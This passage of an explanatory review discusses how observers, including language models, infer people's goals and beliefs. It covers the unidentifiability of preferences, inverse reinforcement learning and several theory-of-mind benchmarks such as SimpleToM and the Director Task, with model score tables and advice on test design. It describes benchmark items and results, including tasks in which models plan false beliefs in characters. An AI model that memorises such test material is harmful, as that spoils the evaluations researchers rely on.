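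Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which one action fits two opposite goals. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house of kings and tens, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, having judged Bob's hand from the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose, having judged his hand from his confidence. The two reward functions in this hand are exact negatives of each other, and under both, Alice acts sensibly given her beliefs.

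An observer could separate Alice's belief from her goal by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. The observer would then know what she believes and could infer from her action which outcome she wanted, assuming she plays sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that observers make many such assumptions whenever they interpret other people.

Economists face the same trade-off in their models of choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chances, which was possible because the researchers could safely assume that the players wanted to win. More often, economists infer what people want by assuming that their beliefs are correct, an assumption that fails when a screen hides the cake.

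### A model that people share

People often agree about what someone wants, even though behaviour alone cannot settle it. Armstrong's *Humans interpreting humans* attributes this agreement to the similar mental machinery people use to judge one another. If a man turns red, shouts and throws a punch, nearly everyone will conclude that he is angry, and he would probably agree. People also tend to judge others with the machinery they use on themselves, so their conclusions often match the other person's own account. This resembles the simulation of similar minds, but Armstrong uses it to justify an explicit assumption that one person's model of another is informative about what the other wants and how rationally they pursue it. A machine cannot learn this assumption just by watching people, so someone has to supply it.

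Agreement alone is weak evidence that the shared model is right, since people who interpret behaviour in the same way would also make the same mistakes. Armstrong himself points out in *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* that people attribute motives to the weather and the stock market. People also do not always agree about one another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Still, an assistant that uses the shared model will tend to interpret people roughly as they interpret themselves, which is a reasonable starting point.

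Supplying the model may be easier than it sounds. A commenter on Armstrong's post argued that we can learn what motivation is from examples, just as we learn what a doorknob is. Armstrong replied that a doorknob exists in the world, whereas a goal is someone's interpretation of an agent. The commenter imagined a new factory worker who keeps hearing a colleague remark that the big machine is "flooping" and, after enough examples, knows roughly what flooping is. Labelled examples of people who want a walk, or want others to accept them, could teach an outsider what wanting is in the same way.

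The two positions are closer than they look, because the labels contain the human interpretation. Language models have trained on a great many such labels, since writers constantly state what people want. This is a good reason to expect a language model to conclude that the woman likes apples, not that she likes cake and chooses against her own preference. The model must still assume that writers usually describe people's wants correctly, because writing is also behaviour and cannot establish this by itself.

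### Learning people's biases from data

Another approach is to have a program learn how people plan. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained why ordinary machine learning would not be enough. In the "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought nobody knew how to do this in general.

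A program that reproduces the table perfectly will imitate the person, mistakes included. To help the person do better, it needs a way to identify those mistakes, which accurate prediction does not provide. Christiano accepts that a simple model of mistakes can work in a narrow domain, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

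*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before it is due and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. A program that instead attributed the delay to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

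To see whether a program could learn such biases, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, then searched for the rewards that would best explain an agent's behaviour. The simulated agents moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or affected by temptation. Half of the twelve kinds of agent also chose with some randomness.

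Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues could not rely on the data alone. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This does not exclude the reversed pair, so they also assumed either that the agent was close to optimal or that the program knew what the agent wanted in some of the tasks. In the first case, they began by training the network to imitate a perfect planner.

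Each method's score was the share of the available reward that someone would collect by planning perfectly for the goals it inferred. With one of the further assumptions, the learned planners averaged 85% to 90%. A network trained to assume noisy but unbiased choices averaged 80%, and one trained to assume perfect choices averaged 67%. The next table shows results for agents that did plan perfectly. Its last column shows how often each method predicted the agent's moves after the walls of the grid changed.

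| Method | Reward collected | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, no learning | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network that starts close to optimal | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network with neither assumption predicted the agent's moves best but learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. It scored the same 2.6% for all twelve kinds of agent, which suggests that the rewards it inferred hardly depended on whose behaviour it had seen. The exact planner predicted moves less well but learned more about what the agent wanted, although several moves are often equally good, which makes the agent's choice hard for any method to predict. These results support Christiano's point that predicting people and finding out what they want are different tasks. In *preferences as an instinctive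 stance*, Armstrong likewise argues that we should attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, and that doing so need not improve our predictions.

The exact planner did well here because its assumption was correct. When the agents chose with random noise but were otherwise unbiased, its score fell to 8.7%. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases helped somewhat, but that the neural planner's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit. Their experiments involved no real people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes skipping the planner and learning directly which rewards go with which behaviour, but this also requires tasks in which someone already knows the rewards.

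### Inferring values from other values

Philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx is more optimistic about how far an observer can get. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, notes that most of what people care about never shows in their behaviour. We can be confident that a stranger does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, even if he has never met one, because a scorpion would threaten his health, which we can assume he values. In this way, an observer can infer some of a person's values from others:

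V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

V(o) is how much the person values an outcome o, and r(o) is how much they value it for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference they expect o to make through another outcome, x, and the sum runs over all such outcomes. Suppose Miriam values avoiding flu at 10 points and believes a vaccine would cut her risk of catching it from 20% to 8%. If she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, it is worth 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 points to her. If she believed the vaccine had no effect, it would be worth 0 points, so the observer has to know her beliefs as well as her values.

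De Font-Reaulx's model lets an observer draw conclusions that go well beyond the behaviour it has seen. An observer using standard inverse reinforcement learning might conclude from Miriam's visit to the clinic that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. With de Font-Reaulx's model, the observer could infer that she wants to avoid flu, and therefore that she would also want to know that a colleague has it.

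But the formula does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If every r(o) changes sign, every V(o) does too, so the reversed values fit together just as well. If Miriam wanted flu and reliably did the opposite of what would serve her wants, she would also get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx treats this kind of ambiguity as a separate problem, on which Bayesian theory of mind makes some progress by using what the observer already knows. When Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can for tuna. An observer that knows Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he made a mistake. But to learn that he hates them, the observer must have assumed something about how he chooses or speaks.

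### Revealing the cake

An observer that can change the situation can learn more about an agent's goals than one that only watches. While the screen hid the cake, the woman's choice left the probability that she prefers apples at 0.5. Suppose the observer now moves the screen aside, makes sure that she has noticed the cake, and offers her the same choice. The probability rises to 0.9 if she takes the apple again and falls to 0.1 if she takes the cake. This test distinguishes a preference for apples from ignorance of the cake, which repeating the choice with the cake hidden could not do, however many times it was repeated.

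In inverse reinforcement learning, behaviour in one environment leaves some of the reward function undetermined, even when the observer knows the planner. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, many reward functions produce exactly the same policy. For example, adding a bonus for arriving in a place and an equivalent penalty for leaving it, with suitable discounting, would not change the agent's behaviour.

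Changing the environment can remove this ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an observer that can choose how actions lead from one state to another and then watch the agent act. The observer can recover as much of the reward function as is theoretically possible, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two sufficiently different environments are typically enough to determine the reward function except for an added constant, which doesn't affect the agent's choices.

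These proofs assume that the planner's form is known. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that experiments can resolve the ambiguity for an agent that plans optimally, but point out that experiments may not resolve it for an agent that might not plan optimally. The reversed pair predicts the same action as the intended pair in every environment, including the one where the woman can see the cake.

Suppose the observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the woman tends to pick what she likes less, with the same probability of 0.9, and that this is independent of her tastes. After she takes the apple with the cake in view, the probability that she prefers apples is 0.892 instead of 0.9. If she keeps taking the apple, the probability approaches 0.99 but can't exceed it, because her choices don't change the observer's 1% prior. An observer that initially thought both ways of choosing equally likely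 would stay at 0.5 however often she took the apple, so the experiment is informative only because the observer already assumes that people usually pick what they like.

A different kind of experiment guarantees an outcome in advance. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) counts an outcome as intended if the agent would change its behaviour once the outcome was guaranteed. If someone promises to bring the woman an apple whatever she does, and she stops reaching for one, getting the apple was the purpose of her reaching. The method suits agents that are close to rational. It can identify what her behaviour was directed at, which is the same under the intended and reversed pairs. But the pairs differ on whether she is better off with the apple, which an assistant also needs to know.

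### Agents unlike people

We can reasonably assume that people usually pick what they like, because they are like us and their own accounts mostly agree. This assumption is less secure for other agents. A commenter on Armstrong's post *how an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* observes that ants like sugar, but nobody expects every ant within ten miles to set off for a spill on the kitchen counter. An observer who did not know how little ants can perceive would conclude that most of them do not care for sugar. Armstrong replied that the observer then has to distinguish not knowing about the sugar from not caring about it, and both from being unable to plan the whole way to it.

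This problem is severe with AI systems. An observer watching a dog near unattended food can assume the dog wants the food and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of both an AI system's beliefs and its goals, so many combinations of the two fit its behaviour. They can give the system new information and see whether it acts differently, as with the cake, but they have weaker grounds for assuming that it plans as a person would. Their habit of reading motives into behaviour evolved for understanding people and may mislead them.

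The difficulty also arises when the observer is the unfamiliar mind. Armstrong imagines an alien who studies humans and decides that they mean what they say in public while feeling strong emotion, because her own species does. She finds plenty of evidence for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private but keep obeying them, so their behaviour seems to match the praise. When people calmly tell her in private that she is wrong, she discounts it because, by her theory, calm private remarks are insincere.

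Another commenter suggests that she look for facts that people have a motive to lie about, and check whether their public or private statements are more often true. This could correct her views about honesty in general, but it would help less with preferences, because there is no independent record of what people want. Armstrong holds that she needs some assumptions that she cannot get from observation, but says it is unclear whether a few trivial ones would be enough or she would need many detailed ones.

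## Whether models act on the perspective they report

An assistant might correctly report that the woman in the apple scene never saw the cake, but still treat her as if she had turned it down. Psychologists therefore distinguish explicit theory of mind, the ability to state what someone sees, knows or believes, from applied theory of mind, the ability to use this to predict or judge what the person does, or to decide what to do for them.

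An explicit question tests only whether a system can identify what an agent perceives or believes, while an applied question also tests whether it can work out how the agent's beliefs and desires lead to actions. Inferring goals also requires understanding that link, so a system that identifies beliefs correctly but ignores them when it considers actions will infer the wrong goals.

### Predicting what an unaware person will do

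Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, ask both kinds of question about the same story. Their benchmark has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
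3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human checkers judged valid.

The third question comes closest to goal inference. If Mary knew about the mould, her paying would suggest that she didn't mind it, or that she wanted the can for something other than eating. If she didn't know, it would suggest only that she wanted crisps.

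Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, of which GPT-5 was the newest. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |

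GPT-5 almost always answered correctly that the person was unaware, but it mispredicted her behaviour in more than a third of the stories. It also did worse than o1-preview, an older model, on both applied questions. Many of the judgement scores are far below 50%, so those models regularly judged a sensible purchase to be unreasonable. This is an egocentric error, because the purchase would have been unreasonable for someone who knew what the reader knows. Gu and colleagues report that people are more consistent across the three questions.

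The gap between scores on the first and third questions is less reliable than it looks. The main character is unaware in every story, so the right answers are always that she doesn't know and that her action was reasonable. A model that tends to answer "no" would do well on awareness and badly on judgement without considering her at all. Llama-3.2-1B, with only about a billion parameters, scored 91.8% on awareness but 22.1% on behaviour, so a high awareness score may not require much understanding. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the crisps were worth buying.

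The behaviour question avoids both problems because it offers two actions to choose between. A model could still answer it wrongly if it expects a story that mentions mould to have someone find it later.

Gu and colleagues then tried to close the gap in three models. In one condition, they told the model to think step by step. In another, they included the question about awareness and the model's own answer in the prompt.

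| Model | Behaviour, no help | Behaviour, step by step | Behaviour, reminder | Judgement, no help | Judgement, step by step | Judgement, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 62.8% | 82.8% | 15.3% | 39.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 10.0% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 77.2% | 96.9% | 24.9% | 39.4% | 84.1% |

The reminder improved predictions of behaviour much more than step-by-step reasoning did. One of GPT-4o's answers shows why reasoning alone may not be enough. In the scenario, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside towards the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned at some length about the neighbour's safety and concluded that he would keep his distance and call animal control. It assumed that he knew or suspected that the snake was there, without considering how he could have known.

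### How much a reminder recovers

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found an even wider gap on the same stories. Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the person knew in 99.4% of cases but correctly predicted her behaviour in only 28.9%. When reminded of her mental state, it predicted correctly in 63.2%.

Saxena and colleagues wanted to know whether models that fail to predict an agent's behaviour lack the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or have it and fail to use it. For about a third of the questions, the model could predict the behaviour when reminded of the agent's belief, which supports the second explanation, although the reminder also hints that the belief is relevant. They caution that these corrected answers do not show that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that the remaining errors do not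 show that it lacks the ability.

Training a small set of extra weights on answered questions just before each test raised Llama's behaviour score to 37.1% without the reminder and 69.7% with it, so most of the gain came from the reminder. Putting answered examples in the prompt raised the behaviour score to 66.0%, but the judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the examples had taught the model to consider what the person knew, both scores should have risen. The model may have learned only what kind of answer was right for the question in the example.

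The study covered three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, the size of the gap is uncertain. Gu and colleagues measured different scores for a model of the same name, with 88.1% on awareness, 38.5% on behaviour and 54.6% on judgement. The scores may differ because the two teams obtained the model's answers in different ways.

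### Which object does the director want?

In Mary's story, a model has to predict someone else's action. An assistant more often has to choose its own action, as when a person asks it to fetch something. Psychologists study this with the Director Task, which Boaz Keysar and colleagues introduced in 2000. A participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots that hold objects. The director cannot see into some of the slots, and the procedure makes clear that only objects both people can see are part of the game.

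The director asks for "the small candle", but the smallest candle is in a slot the director cannot see into, so the participant should pass the smallest candle they can both see. Reaching for the one hidden from the director is an egocentric error. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a related experiment in which children of about six made egocentric reaches 52% of the time and adults 24%. Other research has found that adults make more errors when they follow a director than when they follow a rule that excludes the same objects, so the difficulty does not come only from having to ignore some of the objects.

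The task is a form of goal inference, in which the goal is to have a particular object moved and the evidence is what the director says:

Pr(object | words) ∝ Pr(words | object, what the director sees) × Pr(object | what the director knows of)

Suppose there are three blocks, and a partition hides the largest from the director. The director asks for "the largest block". A director who doesn't know about the hidden block cannot be asking for it, so the prior probability that they mean it is zero. The medium block fits the words because it is the largest one the director can see. A listener who used their own view would choose the hidden block. If the partition were glass, the same words would mean the largest of the three.

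The prior is zero only if the director doesn't know about the hidden block. People can ask for things they can't see, such as milk in a closed fridge. Keysar's procedure rules this out, but a short prompt to a model may not.

### Asking first what the director can see

In Guo and colleagues' rendered version, published in October 2026, the director faces the model across a table of three or four numbered blocks, and a partition hides the largest from the director. The model reads the director's instruction, "move the largest block", and must say which block it will move. In one version of the prompt, it must first say which blocks the director can see. Each model answered each version 800 times, five times for each of 160 scenes.

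The models included several from OpenAI. In the GPT-5.6 family, Sol is the flagship, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. In GPT-6, Astra is the most capable, and Sol and Luna are cheaper. The intended block in the table is the largest one the director can see.

| Model | Chose intended block, no question first | Chose intended block, question first | Chose hidden block, no question first | Chose hidden block, question first |
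|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6% | 81.0% | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 91.1% | 46.8% | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90.8% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.3% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.0% | 7.9% | 37.3% | 78.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.3% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 51.4% | 24.9% | 41.8% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 56.0% | 55.8% | 20.8% | 20.4% |

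Asking about the director's view made six GPT models choose the hidden block more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points. They answered that question correctly 88% to 97% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B also chose the hidden block more often, while Grok 4.6 and Muse Glimmer-30B showed no clear change.

GPT-6 Astra, which answered only with the question first, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies. Guo and colleagues do not report how often it chose the intended block, and a model can avoid the hidden block without choosing the intended one. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, rarely chose the hidden block without the question, but in 32% of its replies it chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it, apparently because it took "largest" to refer to the number.

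A second version of the request was about which block the director means by "the largest block". Asking first about the director's view made GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol choose the hidden block 49 to 88 points more often when the request was about what the model would move, but at most 3.6 points more often when it was about what the director meant. These models could therefore work out which block the director meant, and did so when asked about it explicitly.

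Guo and colleagues tested several other explanations. Asking first how many blocks were on the table changed the GPT models' rate of choosing the hidden block by no more than 5.4 points, so an extra question alone does not produce the effect. Telling a model which blocks the director could see had much less effect than asking it to work this out. Putting the question about the director's view after the request still raised the rate of choosing the hidden block by 19 to 63 points in GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol.

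### A failed perspective or another reading of the request

Guo and colleagues argue that asking a model to describe the director's view changes how it understands the request that follows, so a wrong move after a correct report may not be a failure to use the director's perspective. They compare this to surveys that ask people about their relationship and then about their life as a whole. People may leave the relationship out of the second answer because they have just covered it. Similarly, a model that has just described the director's view may take "which will you move?" as a question about its own view.

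The results of small changes in wording support this. When asked which block the director "wants" them to move, the six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 76 percentage points less often. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol almost never chose it, but GPT-6 Luna still chose it in 63% of replies. When asked for the number on the block "that you will move", four of the models chose the hidden block even more often than with the original wording.

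Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer-30B write out their reasoning, so Guo and colleagues could look for the two kinds of failure directly. GPT-6 Astra classified the reasoning, and two people who checked a sample agreed with nearly all of its classifications. After being asked about the director's view, Qwen chose the hidden block 334 times. In 318 of these cases it wrote in its reasoning that the director could not see the block, so it had the right perspective but did not apply it. Muse chose the hidden block 163 times, and in 160 of these cases it reasoned as if the director could see the block, so its perspective was wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but here it fits the models' descriptions of the director's view, which were correct in only about 65% of Muse's replies and 95% of Qwen's.

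Some of the GPT models may have had a defensible reason for choosing the hidden block. The prompt did not say that the director was unaware of it, so a model could suppose the director knew it was there. To check this, Guo and colleagues asked which blocks the director *knows* are on the table instead of which ones the director can see. In replies that left the hidden block out of that list, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose it at most 5% of the time. These models may have made the wrong moves because they believed the director knew about the block, though the new question may also have changed how they read the request.

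That defence does not work for GPT-6 Sol and the two Luna models, which still chose the hidden block in 36% to 47% of such replies. A director who doesn't know that a block exists cannot be asking for it. Reading the request differently explains the error but doesn't excuse it, because the point of taking the speaker's perspective is to work out what the request means.

Guo and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt saying that the director doesn't know about the blocks out of view, and so refers only to those in view. With this addition, fewer than 1% of replies correctly reported the director's perspective but still chose the hidden block. The six GPT models chose the intended block in 53% to 96% of replies, and when they chose another block, it was usually the visible one with the largest number. The added sentence makes the task more like Keysar's, in which participants also learn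 the rules in advance. But it also tells the model something it would otherwise have to infer, and that people seldom spell out when they ask for things at home or at work.

### When the same question helps

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect two months earlier. They showed nine models 12 scenes in which a partition hid a block from the director, and the models moved the right block in 12.0% of cases. When the prompt first asked which blocks the director could see, the rate rose to 59.3%.

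Models varied widely around both averages. Without the question, Gemini 3.0 Pro was right in all 12 scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and the other seven models in none. With it, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right in all 12, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were each right in 10, and GPT-5.4 was still right in none.

GPT-5.5 is the only model that both teams tested. When first asked about the director's view, it chose the intended block at similar rates in the two studies, in 10 of 12 scenes for Zhang and colleagues and in 80% of replies for Guo and colleagues. Without that question, it was right in none of the 12 scenes but in 93% of Guo and colleagues' replies. The main thing to explain is therefore why it did so badly without the question in Zhang and colleagues' study.

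One possible explanation is how much the models reasoned. Zhang and colleagues describe their low scores as results without chain-of-thought (step-by-step) reasoning, whereas Guo and colleagues ran every model at medium reasoning effort. If a model answers at once, the question may prompt it to consider the director for the first time. A model that reasons may do this anyway, in which case the question would help little and could more easily mislead it. The two studies also used different scenes, wording and block labels, and Guo and colleagues say their data cannot show which difference matters.

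Zhang and colleagues ruled out poor visual perception as the main cause of the low scores. When they removed the partition, or moved the director to the model's side of the table, all seven models they retested chose the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes. In both controls, though, the right block was also the largest or smallest from the model's own position. The controls show that the models could compare sizes and follow the instruction, but they don't show how the models interpreted a request from someone with a different view.

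The comparison with people is harder to interpret. It uses the gap between a group's accuracy at reporting what the director sees and its accuracy at moving the right object. The average gap was 59 points for the models, about the same as for teenagers of 14 to 17, and about 44 for adults. But a model can have a small gap because it does badly at both tasks. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of 42 points, close to the adult figure, because it got only 5 of 12 reports right and never moved the right block.

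### Planning what someone else will believe

An agent can also use theory of mind to influence what others believe. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models produce specified beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, a model might need Olivia to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is really in the lobby. It can bring her into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her out, and then move the machine to the lobby, taking the role Anne has in the Sally-Anne test.

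The 600 tasks required up to three such results at once, and some concerned what one character thinks another believes. For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the same beliefs arise and asked each model about those beliefs. The table shows how often each model succeeded on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. A model passed the question version only if it answered every question about the story correctly.

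| Model | Answered the questions | Produced the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3% | 0.0% |

The four stronger models were about equally good at answering questions, but only GPT-5 acted about as well as it answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the four in the first column, yet it produced the required beliefs less than half as often as GPT-5.

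GPT-5's answers also only weakly predicted which tasks it could do. It produced the right beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and in 73% of those whose questions it had failed. A model that acts can choose its own sequence of events, which may be easier to follow than the story in the question version. A correct report may therefore not always be necessary for a correct action.

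Forty people also attempted 15 of the tasks each by dragging characters and objects around a screen. They did better than every model except GPT-5, although their lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant. Their success varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hospital, a hotel and a wedding. The comparison is approximate because the people used a visual interface and had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind.

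These tasks test whether a model can infer what a character believes from the information available to that character, and GPT-5 could evidently use such inferences to plan. They do not test goal inference, because the characters have no goals of their own and go wherever the model sends them, whereas a real colleague might refuse to leave the kitchen or come back early for coffee.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. It tests "functional" theory of mind, meaning theory of mind that shows in an agent's actions. Guo and colleagues list it among the tests that ask for a belief alongside an action. If an agent in such a test states the right belief and then does the wrong thing, it may have failed to use the belief, or the question about the belief may have changed what it did. To tell which happened,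 researchers need to run the same task without the question.

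## How to test whether a system used the other agent's perspective

A system can give the right answer about what another agent wants without considering that agent's perspective. To find out whether the system considered it, a tester can change only what the agent knew and see whether the system's answer changes.

For the apple scene, the test requires three versions of one story. In each version, an apple and a cake are on the table, a screen stands in front of the cake, and the woman takes the apple.

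1. The screen is clear, and she sees both the apple and the cake.
2. The screen is opaque and went up before she arrived. She has never seen the cake, and nobody has told her about it.
3. The screen is opaque, but she saw the cake before the screen went up.

With the same numbers as before, the probability that she prefers apples should be 0.9 in the first version, 0.5 in the second and 0.9 in the third. The second and third versions end in identical scenes, so only what happened earlier can justify different answers. Luo and Baillargeon's infant study had much the same three conditions.

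| What the system responds to | Clear screen | Opaque screen, cake never seen | Opaque screen, cake seen earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she knew | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| What is on the table | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The word "screen" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The words "opaque screen" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The system in the last row would pass a test with only the first two versions. It might be reacting to a phrase, or it might work out her line of sight correctly but keep no record of what she saw earlier. A fourth version, with the cake in plain view and an empty plate behind the opaque screen, can distinguish these two explanations. A system that checks her line of sight should answer 0.9, while one that reacts to the phrase will still answer 0.5.

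The ideal answers assume that half of all people prefer apples and that people take what they prefer nine times out of ten. The tester can state these assumptions in the prompt or, in a separate session, ask the system to estimate the character's tastes from a story that stops before she reaches for the apple. Her reaching for it should leave that estimate unchanged in the second version and raise it by the same amount in the other two.

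The story must also make clear what she knew. If it is unclear whether someone mentioned the cake to her, an answer of 0.63 in the second version may reflect reasonable uncertainty. In the third version, she must remember the cake and have no reason to think that someone has eaten it.

### Reading a set of scores

The next table gives invented scores for three imaginary systems, each averaged over 100 stories. The last column is the average distance from the ideal answers.

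| Invented system | Clear screen | Cake never seen | Cake seen earlier | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

B and C have almost the same average error but fail in different ways. B ignores what the woman knew, and C treats her as ignorant whenever there is an opaque screen. The differences between versions are more informative than the average error. From the first version to the second, the answer should fall by 0.4. A's answer falls by 0.32, B's by 0.02 and C's by 0.34. From the first version to the third, the answer should not change, but C's falls by 0.31.

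Averages can also hide errors within a single version. System A might have answered 0.56 every time the woman had never seen the cake, or it might have answered 0.5 in 85 stories and 0.9 in the other 15, which would mean it ignored the fact that she hadn't seen the cake in about one story in seven. A system that answered 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half would average 0.5, the correct answer. The tester should report individual answers and count a story as passed only if the system gets all three versions right. This standard is strict, like Kosinski's all-or-nothing marking. If errors are independent, a system that gets each version right 90% of the time would pass only 73% of the stories.

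### Controls

Hu, Sosa and Ullman, in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, warn that a model can be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. They compare this to the mirror test, which checks whether an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead reaches for the dot after seeing its reflection. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognising itself, though the test could still be a good one for children.

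The access test needs controls for similar reasons.

| Control | Example | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A cupboard door or a pile of books hides the cake | The system reacts to a familiar word |
| New settings | A mechanic chooses between two tools, or a clerk between two files | The system has memorised a kind of story |
| Questions about visibility and memory | Could she see the cake when she reached? Had she seen it earlier? | The system failed to track her access, so the fault is not in the goal inference |
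| Prompts with and without a perspective question | The tester asks about her tastes alone, or asks first what she knew | The system considers her view only when prompted, or the extra question changes its answer |
| Agents with unusual preferences | She regularly chooses raw onion over cake | The system answers with what most people like |

Wording can give away the answer even when the facts of the story are right. Hu and colleagues discuss a published test story in which the label on a hard drive "confusingly" gives the wrong contents. The word may lead a reader to expect the character to be confused, although her boss then tells her what the drive really holds. In the apple story, a sentence such as "she has no idea that there is a cake" would have a similar effect. It would be better for the second and third versions to differ in one word, saying that the screen went up *before* or *after*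 she sat down at the table, so that the system has to work out what she saw.

A system can also get the right answer by relying on what is typical. In Hu and colleagues' example, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually there. Testers can guard against the same shortcut in goal inference by using agents with unusual preferences, but they have to set the ideal answer carefully. If only 2% of people prefer onion to cake, seeing an agent choose onion once, with both in full view, should raise the probability that the agent prefers onion to only about 0.16. After three such choices, it should be about 0.94. A system is therefore right to doubt the first choice, and relies too heavily on typical tastes only if it still answers "cake" after several.

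Controls that make a story harder can themselves cause failures. Altered stories like Ullman's also test reasoning about transparent materials. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list these extra demands, test them separately and measure how people do instead of assuming they would be perfect. For the access test, that means checking that the system knows people can see through clear plastic. They also recommend using models that stay fixed and are preferably open, because a company can train a closed model on the items it failed, raising its score even if its method has not changed.

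### A benchmark in which nothing is hidden

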